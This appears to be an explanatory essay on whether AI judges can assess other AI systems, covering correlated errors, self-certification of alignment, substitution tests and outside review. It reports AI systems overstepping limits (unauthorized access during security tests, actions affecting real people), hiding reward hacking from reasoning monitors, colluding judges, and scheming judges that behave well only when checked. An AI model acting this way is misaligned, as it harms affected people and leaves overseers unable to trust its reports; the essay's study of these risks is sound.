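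AI judges' shared errors often seem to come from the question as well as from the judges' common training. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities and tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. Errors were not noticeably more alike within model families than across them, and mistakes in the answer key explained little of the pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that they erred on the same cases. Possible causes included shared training, unstated grading conventions, and disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct grades.

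A judge can also share a model's error because it hasn't seen the relevant evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then told the user that the passages did not give a cost. A judge that saw only this answer approved it all three times. When the judge also saw the passages, it identified the one that gave a price per square foot. A human who saw only the answer would probably have approved it too, and the easiest remedy for either judge is to supply the passages.

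### Whether a human judge fails differently

Human judges share errors too, just as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. People also pass their mistakes on to models, which learn from human writing and then from human approval. If raters reward confident but false answers, a model learns to give such answers, and the same raters are likely to approve them again.

There is some evidence that models inherit human errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by three older models with those of a human forecasting community. Before the release of ChatGPT, when few forecasters could have copied a language model, the community overestimated and underestimated the same kinds of events as the models (a correlation of 0.87). But the correlation is based on only five categories of question, and the resemblance disappeared in a smaller set of later questions.

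Spiro also reports that the three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other research. Some correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as panels of models. Ten human raters were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. However, Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 human raters as correct. If most raters made the same mistake, a model that avoided it would be marked wrong. High agreement between models and human raters could likewise reflect shared mistakes.

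A better test needs correct answers that don't come from human opinion. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested 136 members of the public and four AI models on 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in legal disputes, such as pictures of damaged goods, and 1,200 AI-generated imitations. They had made the imitations themselves, so they knew which images were real. The correlation in which images were judged correctly was 0.66 to 0.84 between any two models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. All four models missed the same 38.8 percent of the fakes. If four detectors with the same average skill made errors independently, about 10 percent of the fakes would be missed by all four.

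People sometimes identified fake pictures by asking whether the scene made sense. One picture showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models confidently classified it as real, but one participant judged it fake because nobody would serve burnt toast that way.

This is good evidence that people add something, but they add less than the low correlation suggests, because someone guessing at random would also have a low correlation with the models. People caught 48.5 percent of the fakes from one of the hardest image generators, while the models caught 5.9 percent. But people also called 35.8 percent of the real photographs fake, a mistake the models never made. Someone who called images fake at that rate without looking at them would have caught 35.8 percent of those fakes, so people's eyesight and experience accounted for only about 13 points of the 48.5.

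A correlation alone therefore can't show that a human adds useful independence. Researchers would need to have the human judge cases whose answers are known from some other source, before seeing the AI's verdict. They would then count how many of the AI judges' shared errors the human caught and how many correct verdicts the human rejected. Suppose a panel of AI judges gives 10,000 verdicts and 200 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 40 percent of the errors corrects 80 verdicts, but if the reviewer also overturns 2 percent of the 9,800 correct verdicts, that adds 196 new errors. The reviewer might still be valuable if a disagreement led to an investigation instead of reversing the verdict.

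The researchers should also compare the human with other possible second judges, such as a smaller model, a formal proof checker or an AI judge that sees different evidence. If one of these caught more of the shared errors at the same false alarm rate, independence would be a reason to use it instead of the human. The independence argument for a human second judge therefore depends on the task and could weaken or strengthen as models change.

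Such a test requires cases with known answers, and researchers lack these for alignment. They therefore cannot measure how often a human and an AI judge would both be wrong on the same alignment cases, even if both were trying to answer honestly.

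## Whether an AI can judge that AIs are aligned

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model is aligned, so it has an older model review thousands of logs of the new model's work. The older model finds no problems, but the company trained both models in much the same way. If its training methods gave the new model a hidden aim, they may have given the older model the same one.

The argument against this kind of self-certification runs as follows.

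1. An AI judge may have the flaw it is looking for.
2. A misaligned judge could answer correctly whenever people check it, so a good record on checked cases does not show that the judge is aligned.
3. Its verdict that another model is aligned therefore adds nothing until people have established the judge's own alignment.

If an AI judge could tell which of its answers people would check, it could judge well on only those. To prevent this, people could wait until the judge had given all its answers and then check a random sample. The judge would then have to judge well nearly every time to avoid being caught. But people would need to know the right answers themselves, and for questions about alignment they seldom do.

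The verdict can still add some information. Suppose the new model has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned. A sound judge approves 95 percent of aligned models and 20 percent of misaligned ones, while a compromised judge approves everything. The table shows how likely an approved model is to be misaligned.

| Doubt about the judge | Chance that an approved model is misaligned |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3% |
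| 10% chance that it is compromised | 3.2% |
| 50% chance that it is compromised | 6.4% |
| Compromised exactly when the model is misaligned | 10.5% |

A judge with an even chance of being compromised still provides some evidence if its flaw is unrelated to the model's. But if the judge is compromised exactly when the model is misaligned, its approval is worthless as evidence of alignment. It is even slight evidence of misalignment, because a sound judge sometimes rejects an aligned model, while a compromised one approves every model. The argument is therefore strongest against a judge that is a copy or close relative of the model, although judges from different companies often share errors too.

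It also applies much more to approvals than to accusations. If a judge reports that a model broke into a computer system, people can check the log. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million logs for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

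People can confirm the four incidents from the logs, but the finding that there were no others depends on Claude's reading of millions of logs. Claude found the known cases again, which is some evidence that it searched properly, though four cases are very few. An earlier AI search missed a whole set of relevant logs, which Anthropic noticed while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

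### Chains and circles of judges

If people must first establish that the judge is aligned, they may want a second judge to check it, and then a third to check the second. The chain has to end somewhere, and some people conclude that a human must judge every model in it.

The self-certification argument does not require humans to judge every model's alignment. Suppose people have established one model's alignment without relying on any AI's word. If that model is also competent, they can rely on its verdict about the next model, and on that model's verdict about the one after. The chain needs an independent starting point, and each step has to be sound. The starting point could be a human judgment, but a mathematical proof or a reliable way to read a model's aims from its internal activity would also work, if anyone had one.

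However, a longer chain is more likely to contain a wrong verdict. If each verdict has a 98 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 82 percent for ten verdicts and 67 percent for twenty. A human judge at every link would help only if people could still judge the later models, and the main reason to build such a chain is that they might not be able to. An independent check partway along would help more, because later verdicts would no longer depend on the earlier ones being right.

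Judges can also form a circle. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, asked eight language models to answer questions from an online forum. The models also compared pairs of answers, without knowing who wrote them, against a written description of a value such as kindness. From these comparisons the researchers estimated T_ij, the share of judge i's trust that goes to model j. Each model's score t_j is then

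t_j = Σ_i t_i T_ij

The higher a model's own score, the more its judgments of other models count. The scores are well defined even though each depends on the rest, because only one set of scores that adds up to 1 satisfies the equation.

The weighting assumes that a model that behaves better is a better judge. Chang and colleagues think this is probably true of kindness but perhaps not of plain speaking. If the assumption fails, the method can strengthen a shared flaw. Suppose models A and B favor flattery, and each gives 45 percent of its trust to A, 45 percent to B and 10 percent to C. C marks flattery down, so it gives A and B 20 percent each and itself 60 percent. If all three judges counted equally, C would score 27 percent. The weighting lowers its score to 20 percent because A and B's approval of each other gives their opinions more weight.

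In practice, the models' scores resembled people's. Seven people, including some of the researchers, made the same comparisons for kindness. Chang and colleagues report an average distance of 0.313 both between a person's scores and a model's and between two people's scores. But their average for people includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those zeros, it is about 0.37, so the models' scores were somewhat closer to people's than people's were to one another's. The method also ranked 15 models in nearly the right order on difficult science questions, although nobody gave the judges the answers.

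Asking the models to rate themselves worked less well. Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score for kindness but came sixth of the eight, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated itself lowest and came third.

EigenBench measures average behavior, as its designers stress, so a model that was kind in nearly every conversation and treacherous in one would score well. When Chang and colleagues added models instructed to favor one another, those models' scores rose. A group of models that judge one another can show which models the group prefers, but it lacks the independent starting point that a chain of judges needs.

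### How honest judges could be wrong

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, argue that judgments about whether an AI is aligned could go badly wrong even if every AI involved was honest. They set aside scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

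One possible plan is for AI agents to work with human researchers to assess the next generation of agents. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agents are not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the new agents, which then help to assess their successors. At first, people set the research goals and assemble the assessment. Later, the agents invent the methods and write the assessments, and people act more like a funding body that reviews the results of its grants.

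Nobody can safely test whether a powerful AI would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance, so researchers study proxies, such as a model's answers to honesty tests, its internal activity, or the behavior of a weaker model they have deliberately given a flaw. Someone must then decide how much these results reveal about the powerful AI. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task" because it has no clear standard of success and human judgment about it is systematically flawed.

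The assessors also have to combine many results that may share a weakness. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a model is not scheming but rest on the same assumption. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the model is scheming. If it isn't, all ten papers will be reassuring. If it is, each paper has an even chance of missing the scheming. If the papers' errors were independent, ten reassuring papers would reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 4,100.

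Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case the papers would be reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 41, and ten more papers that rest on the same assumption would hardly change it. Even if all the papers were honest and well made, an assessment that treated them as independent would understate the risk a hundredfold.

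Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI research to be harder to find than mistakes in human research. Training rewards agents for work that people approve, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model taking the test. They can produce more work than reviewers have time to read, and copies of one model may all make the same mistakes. Eventually, their arguments may depend on concepts that people cannot follow.

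Other sciences recover from mistakes because later work exposes them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light traveled through an ether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. With alignment, a company might deploy a dangerous model because of a mistaken assessment before anyone found the mistake.

This argument counts against trusting the verdict whether a human or an AI gives it. Bowkis and colleagues blame human judgment for much of the problem, and they expect serious undetected errors in human assessments too. They argue that AI will make the problem worse but do not measure by how much. They propose to study this with completed research projects that a model has not seen, and with tasks that experts can check but other people cannot. If they are right, a company with a weak assessment needs better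 evidence or more time before deployment, and having a human sign the assessment would provide neither.

### A penalty that hid the evidence

Bowkis and colleagues note that people can still catch misbehavior in current models partly because the models often write down what they intend to do. Google has shown how easily a developer can lose this evidence.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During training, terms related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with cheating increased by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a similar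 run where the grading no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

If those features of the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. A judge that read only the reasoning and looked for talk of cheating would have reported an improvement while the cheating got worse.

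A human judge with the same evidence would have made the same mistake. Google could see what had happened because its researchers also examined the solutions. Dragan and Popa (2026) present the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. This policy preserves evidence for both human and AI judges, but reserving the verdict for humans would not.

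### Starting with research that people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful, because people can check some alignment research much better than the rest. He distinguishes three kinds of work: work that aims to improve a number; ordinary science, which people test by experiment or mathematics; and conceptual work, which they can evaluate only by thinking about it. People have a much weaker record of agreeing on conceptual questions, such as those in philosophy, than on the other two kinds. Carlsmith would automate the experimental part of alignment research first, so that AIs could do an enormous amount of it, including research on how to evaluate the conceptual part.

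He also distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to have invented so much detail. If Bob were superintelligent, he could easily have invented it all, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. People often know that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research. They usually know less about whether an AI is, so they have to examine its work more closely.

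Experiments can supply some of the missing knowledge. Suppose people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1 and see whether it also does well at level 2. If it does, they have some reason to expect that a model trained on what they can grade will also do well at level 3. But a scheming AI could manipulate this evidence, as Carlsmith acknowledges. His plan therefore needs developers to avoid creating scheming AIs or to detect them. The alternative is to get good research from AIs that are scheming, which he calls "quite scary".

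He is somewhat reassured because companies face similar problems in automating biology and software and have strong reasons to solve them. But a company can usually retry a failed training run, while a mistake in a safety assessment might be catastrophic.

Carlsmith's first stage has begun. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a project from an Anthropic fellowship program. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten known faults in small open models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor and received a score from three to five public tests, whose questions it never saw. The top-scoring methods improved the models on all ten faults in an additional test that the researchers kept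 hidden.

The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people experienced in AI safety, covering seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, and the people could not. The winning method was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably raised its score. The result is still strong evidence that agents can do useful alignment research cheaply, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and the people were paid $150.

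In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours of work, that version scored 65 percent on an audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. A weaker model can therefore do much of the work of aligning a stronger one, at least as this audit measures alignment.

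Claude models filled most of the roles in the study. They did the research, checked the code for rule-breaking and, in audits of the small models, both set up the situations and judged the behavior. They caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. That count is a minimum because Claude was looking for cheating by Claude. The main results depend less on Claude judging Claude, because some of the tests are scored by fixed rules and some were hidden from the agents.

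Even fixed rules can miss a pattern across results. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. All ten winning methods made the models worse at following instructions, several by about 10 points, but they passed because each drop was within the margin of error. It is unlikely that all ten would show a drop by chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check could rule out only a collapse. They also acknowledge that their tests are proxies and that the results may not extend to the research that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, where no test can show whether an answer is right.

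### A basin of good deference

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research considers what should happen when people can no longer keep up with the research. He discusses letting AIs do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. He writes that deferring to AIs in a rush would be very dangerous and that he would much rather have more time, but he thinks it may be the best option available if there is no more time.

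The first AIs that people defer to would not have to be perfect. If they were aligned and wise enough, they would make their successors more so, and those would do the same. Greenblatt calls this self-correcting condition a "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists, but thinks it could be very hard to reach.

Whether a chain of AIs corrects itself depends on how many inherited flaws each generation removes and how many it adds. Suppose the first model has 100 flaws, and each generation removes half of the flaws it inherits and adds 10 new ones. The total falls to 60, then 40, then 30, and settles at 20. If each generation instead multiplies the inherited flaws by 1.2 and adds 10 new ones, the total rises from 100 to 130, then 166, then 209. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, the safety assessments might look equally good in both cases.

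Greenblatt recognizes part of this difficulty, since he expects that AIs may not know how much more work their own alignment needs. If there is no basin, he writes, people could defer to AIs on other tasks, but not on the work of making further deference safe. Judgments about alignment would then be among the last that people could hand over.

He also assumes that developers have separately dealt with scheming and anything else that would make tests misleading, such as a model behaving differently because it recognizes a test. Given a good start, he tentatively puts the chance that the AIs would manage the risks above 90 percent, even with only about a month to spare. But his assumptions set aside the question at issue in the self-certification argument, which is whether people could know that they had made a good start. He would improve the odds by deferring to AIs only slightly more capable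 than the task requires, since he thinks they would be less likely to scheme and easier to oversee.

Under Greenblatt's plan, AIs would judge their successors' alignment, but people would keep the long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern Earth and what to do with the resources of space. This is close to the exception Moor made for basic goals, while Bentham's Bulldog would hand over to AIs much of what Greenblatt leaves to people. The AIs would also have to remain corrigible, meaning that they would accept correction from a group of humans or a human institution. The people in charge would keep the final decisions, but they would still have to trust the AIs to tell them when correction was needed.

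### What outside reviewers add

Companies already write documents much like the assessments that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown to the company. The argument relies on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, how Anthropic trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. These grounds are not fully independent. If Anthropic's tests had always missed some kind of misalignment, both the alignment assessment and the experience with earlier models would be falsely reassuring.

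The *Risk Report* also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. Any mistake Claude points out is useful, because people can check it, but Claude's approval would be weak evidence about Claude.

METR has reviewed two parts of Anthropic's Risk Report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

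METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, was more thorough and drew on extensive private data. It covered a different danger, that AI would greatly accelerate AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same danger, and it expected the company to revise the public version.

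METR's staff can therefore disagree with the company in public, and they have no model of their own to sell. But readers have to take much of their reasoning on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. METR at least saw that evidence, whereas the subpostmasters in the Post Office case could not see Horizon's records.

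Even with full access, reviewers would still have to interpret proxies for alignment, such as behavior in tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an AISI test of hacking ability in which Claude Mythos 5, in nine of 43 runs, took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. The logs recorded what the model did. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training may have improved the models, or they may have recognized that they were being tested. Both explanations fit the good behavior, so neither a human reviewer nor an AI judge could choose between them from that behavior alone.

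## Tests of whether an AI judge can replace human judges

Suppose a company wants an AI judge to take over from the staff who rate its chatbot's replies. Whether the AI judge can replace the staff is easier to investigate than alignment, because the company can have both rate the same replies and compare their ratings.

A substitution test is a statistical test of whether an AI judge can take a human judge's place without loss. It compares how often the AI judge agrees with people to how often people agree with one another. The AI judge's agreement rate is hard to interpret without that comparison. If the AI judge matches the majority of the staff on 80 percent of replies, that could be good or bad, depending on how often one member of staff matches the others.

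### Leaving one person out

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a test that needs at least three people to label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.

1. Leave out one person, Ana, and keep the others as the reference group.
2. On each item, see whether Ana's label or the AI's matches more of the group. If they match equally many, count the item for both.
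3. Work out the share of items on which the AI did at least as well as Ana, and the share on which she did at least as well as the AI.
4. Test whether the AI's share is greater than Ana's minus a margin.
5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The AI passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose the AI matches the group better than Ana on 18 of 100 items, Ana does better on 12, and they tie on 70. Counting ties for both, the AI's share is 88 percent and Ana's is 82. A lead of six points on 100 items could easily be luck. But with a margin of ten points, the test only requires evidence that the AI is less than ten points behind Ana, and these results are strong enough.

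The test allows the AI a margin because AI labels are cheaper than human ones. Calderon and colleagues suggest 10 points when the human judges are crowd workers, 15 for trained workers and 20 for experts, whose time costs most, so the AI gets the most leeway against the best human judges. When the researchers varied the margin for four models, almost every model passed on almost every dataset at margins above 30 points, and almost every model failed at margins below 5. Whether an AI passes therefore depends partly on how much quality someone has chosen to give up to save money.

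Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Higher agreement with the majority did not always lead to a better result. GPT-4o matched the majority only 38 percent of the time when sorting pairs of words into 16 kinds of relationship, but it passed because the crowd workers seldom agreed with one another. When comparing chatbot conversations, it matched the majority 68 percent of the time but did not beat any of the three experts.

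Results also varied within a task. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed when judging features involving color but struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetric. A hospital that looked only at the overall result could miss the weakness on shape.

An AI judge can also pass by giving the most common answer. In one dataset, people gave summaries the top score for consistency 89 percent of the time. A small model, Mistral, gave similarly high scores and passed, while the other models gave the top score only about 30 percent of the time. Yet across the whole dataset, Mistral's scores correlated with people's at only 0.12, so it was poor at telling good summaries from bad ones. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight to deal with this.

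### Swapping one label

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to label many of the same items, but companies often collect only a few labels from each person in a large crowd. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test that doesn't require a record of who gave which label. It starts with three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the AI's label, and compares how well the labels agree before and after.

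The test measures agreement, R, as 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement that chance would produce. With k labels per item, the AI passes if the data give enough confidence that

R_mixed − R_human + c · (3/k) · (1 − R_human) > 0

The last term is the margin. By default c is 0.1, which lets disagreement rise by at most a tenth when there are three labels per item. To account for chance, the researchers recalculate the left side hundreds of times, drawing items and labels at random each time. The AI passes if the result is above zero at least 95 percent of the time.

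For example, suppose pairs of people disagree 16 percent of the time, chance would produce 40 percent disagreement, and the margin is 0.04. R_human is then 1 − 16/40, or 0.60. If average disagreement across the panel's pairs rises to 17 percent after the swap, R_mixed is 0.575 and the AI passes. At 18 percent, R_mixed is 0.55 and the AI fails. Because only two of the three pairs in a mixed panel include the AI, it could disagree with people up to about 18.4 percent of the time and still pass.

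Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Some models couldn't handle every kind of material, so there were 201 pairings of a model with a dataset. The AI passed in 71 of them, or 35.3 percent. It passed in 95, or 47.3 percent, when the researchers counted a pass with any of up to five ways of prompting. This second criterion is somewhat lenient, because several attempts on the same items give a model more chances to pass by luck.

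Eleven of the 18 models were small open ones, which lowered the totals. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets using at least one way of prompting. But the task mattered more than the model. With the standard prompt, every model passed at rating restaurant reviews, and none passed at rating hate speech, persuasiveness or how lonely a writer seemed. People agreed very closely about loneliness (0.90), but swapping in even the best model's labels reduced agreement to 0.61.

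The test often needed only about 100 items. Among models that passed with 300 items, the median number needed was 111. In simulations with known right answers, 100 items were enough to pass 88 percent of the judges that were more accurate than the people, and fewer than 5 percent of the less accurate judges passed. The test needed more items when there were only two possible labels. A company would therefore need at least 300 human labels to test a judge on one task, but it could reuse them to test other judges.

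### What a pass means

A pass is evidence that the AI is about as good as a typical member of the panel at the task tested, but not that one AI verdict can replace the whole panel. If three people are each right 90 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97.2 percent of the time. An AI judge as accurate as one of them would pass, but a company that replaced all three with it would increase its error rate from 2.8 to 10 percent.

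Passing the test also means little when human judges barely agree with each other. The test's margin grows with human disagreement, so in simulations where human agreement was below 0.05, a judge that labeled items at random passed in 62 to 92 percent of runs. The random judge never passed when agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Five of their 20 datasets fell below that level.

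Adding the AI's label increased agreement in 49 of the 71 passes. Omar and colleagues think this suggests that the AI was a better choice than another person from the same pool. That inference is reasonable if people's mistakes are mostly independent, because a judge that makes fewer mistakes will then match the others more often.

Neither test can show that the AI is better than the panel as a whole. Calderon and colleagues proved that, by their measure, the best possible judge of items with fixed labels copies the majority vote. A judge that corrects the majority's mistakes scores lower for doing so. Similarly, Hasday's robot judge could never prove more accurate than the appellate judges who set its standard.

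Researchers can check the test better when they have correct answers from another source. One of the image datasets came with independent labels, which people matched 94 percent of the time on average. Omar and colleagues compared 45 combinations of model and prompting method. Nine were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of those passed the test. None of the other 36 passed. This is good evidence that the test works for recognizing everyday objects, a task people usually get right.

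### When the whole panel is wrong

A less accurate AI judge can score higher on these tests than a more accurate one if the human judges share a mistake. Suppose a panel labels replies as safe or unsafe, and half of the replies are actually safe. On 10 percent of replies, everyone on the panel gives the same wrong answer, perhaps because they all believe an outdated rule about a medicine. On the rest, each person is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. One AI judge makes only the shared mistakes, and another is always right. The table compares both AI judges with one more person from the same pool as the panel.

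| Added to the panel | Correct | Matches a given person | Panel agreement | Result with many items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 81% | 83.8% | 0.676 | (the standard) |
| AI that copies the error | 90% | 91% | 0.772 | Passes |
| AI that is always right | 100% | 81% | 0.639 | Fails |

With the margin, agreement must exceed 0.644, so the perfect judge just fails. It would pass the Alternative Annotator Test with a ten-point margin and enough items, but would rank below the copying judge. The perfect judge would do at least as well as the person left out on 89.9 percent of items, compared with 99.9 percent for the copying judge.

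Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that the AI shares with people. When they simulated a shared bias, the test still rejected nearly all the less accurate judges. The simulated bias was milder than the one in this example, though. People who made a mistake tended to choose the same wrong label, but they made mistakes independently of one another, so the simulation did not cover questions that everyone gets wrong.

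A company checking a model's alignment could ask a panel to read logs of the model's work, then test whether an AI judge could replace one of the readers. If the model hid its aims so well that all the readers missed them, an AI judge would lose points for finding them and would pass if it missed them too.

Passing such a test is much stronger evidence that an AI judge can replace human judges when people's responses are the standard, as they are for whether a joke is funny. This holds only if the panel includes the people whose responses count.

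### People the average leaves out

An AI judge can pass such a test by agreeing with most of the panel while consistently disagreeing with a minority. Calderon and colleagues note that often only one person spots offensive language, and that person is frequently from an underrepresented group. If nine people consider a remark harmless and the one person it insults disagrees, a judge that always sides with the nine will still have a high rate of agreement with the panel.

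Omar and colleagues looked for this in a dataset where 123 people had rated the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed when the researchers drew labels from everyone. When they repeated the test within each of 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among the 22 Latinx raters, and one of them also failed in two other groups.

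The failures were narrow, and a good judge might fail one of 13 tests by chance. Three models failed in the same group, but all were compared with the same raters' labels, so this is weaker evidence than three separate studies would be. Still, a company that saw only the overall result would not have known there was anything to investigate.

Testing each group requires someone to decide which groups matter and collect enough labels from each. Omar and colleagues offer another version that does not need group labels and rejects a judge that makes the panel agree too much or too little, but this version needs many more items. In simulations with 300 items, it passed only 52 percent of judges that were exactly as accurate as the human judges.

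Using many AI judges does not easily represent a range of opinion. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 AI judges reproduced the spread of people's answers only about as well as 2.3 to 3.75 people per item.

### Correcting the AI with a human sample

A company can use human and AI judges together. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a way to calculate how many human labels a company needs when it combines the two. According to the paper, replacing human judges entirely may be suitable when the stakes are low and the quality being judged is well defined.

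Prediction-powered inference uses a small sample of human ratings to measure and correct for an AI judge's bias. Suppose a company's AI judge approves 85 percent of 10,000 replies. People then rate another 200 replies chosen at random and approve 78 percent of them, while the AI approves 84 percent of the same 200. The AI's approval rate on this sample is six points too high, so the company subtracts six from 85 and estimates that people would approve 79 percent of all the replies.

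*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the share of good replies by accounting for how often the AI judge rejects good replies and approves bad ones. For example, if a judge approves 90 percent of good replies, 20 percent of bad ones, and 76 percent overall, then 80 percent of the replies are good (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76).

With either method, the AI judge does not have to pass a substitution test, because the company can correct for the judge's bias if it knows what the bias is. But the correction applies only to the average and does not show which verdicts were wrong. The corrected average also includes any error that the people in the sample share.

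### Why a weak judge can at best halve the human work

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how many human labels an AI judge could save. They considered scores of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let r be the correlation between the AI's scores and the true ones. However many answers the AI scores, n true labels combined with its scores give an estimate no more precise than this number of true labels would give alone:

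n / (1 − r²)

They then proved that r² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly. Using such a judge can therefore reduce the number of labels needed by at most half.

A good model makes few mistakes, so even a fairly accurate judge may wrongly flag as many correct answers as there are mistakes to find. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and each of the three judges in the table grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly.

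| What the judge does | r² | What 100 true labels are worth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 100 |
| Misses 5 wrong answers and rejects 5 right ones | 0.20 | 125 |
| Catches all 10 wrong answers but rejects 10 right ones | 0.44 | 180 |

A useful judge and a useless one can therefore have the same agreement rate. A high agreement rate also does little to ensure correct rankings. Dorner and colleagues showed that a judge with 90 percent agreement could overrate one model by ten points and underrate another by ten. So its uncorrected scores would be certain to rank two models correctly only if the models' true scores were more than 20 points apart, but leading models often differ by a point or two.

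In their experiments, the possible savings were usually well below half. They exceeded half only when the judge was much stronger than the model it judged, or somewhat stronger if it could express uncertainty with scores between 0 and 1. Later work is consistent with this. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends an r² of at least 0.4, which makes each human label about 1.5 times as informative. It also warns that perfect agreement on 30 items "raises more questions than it answers". A judge that disagrees with people 5 percent of the time would match them on all 30 about one time in five.

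### When the limit does not apply

The theorem assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, which is often untrue. Formal proofs, for example, are much easier to check than to find. If a judge makes only a fraction f of the model's mistakes, the limit rises from 2 to 2/f, so a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model could in principle make each label worth up to 20.

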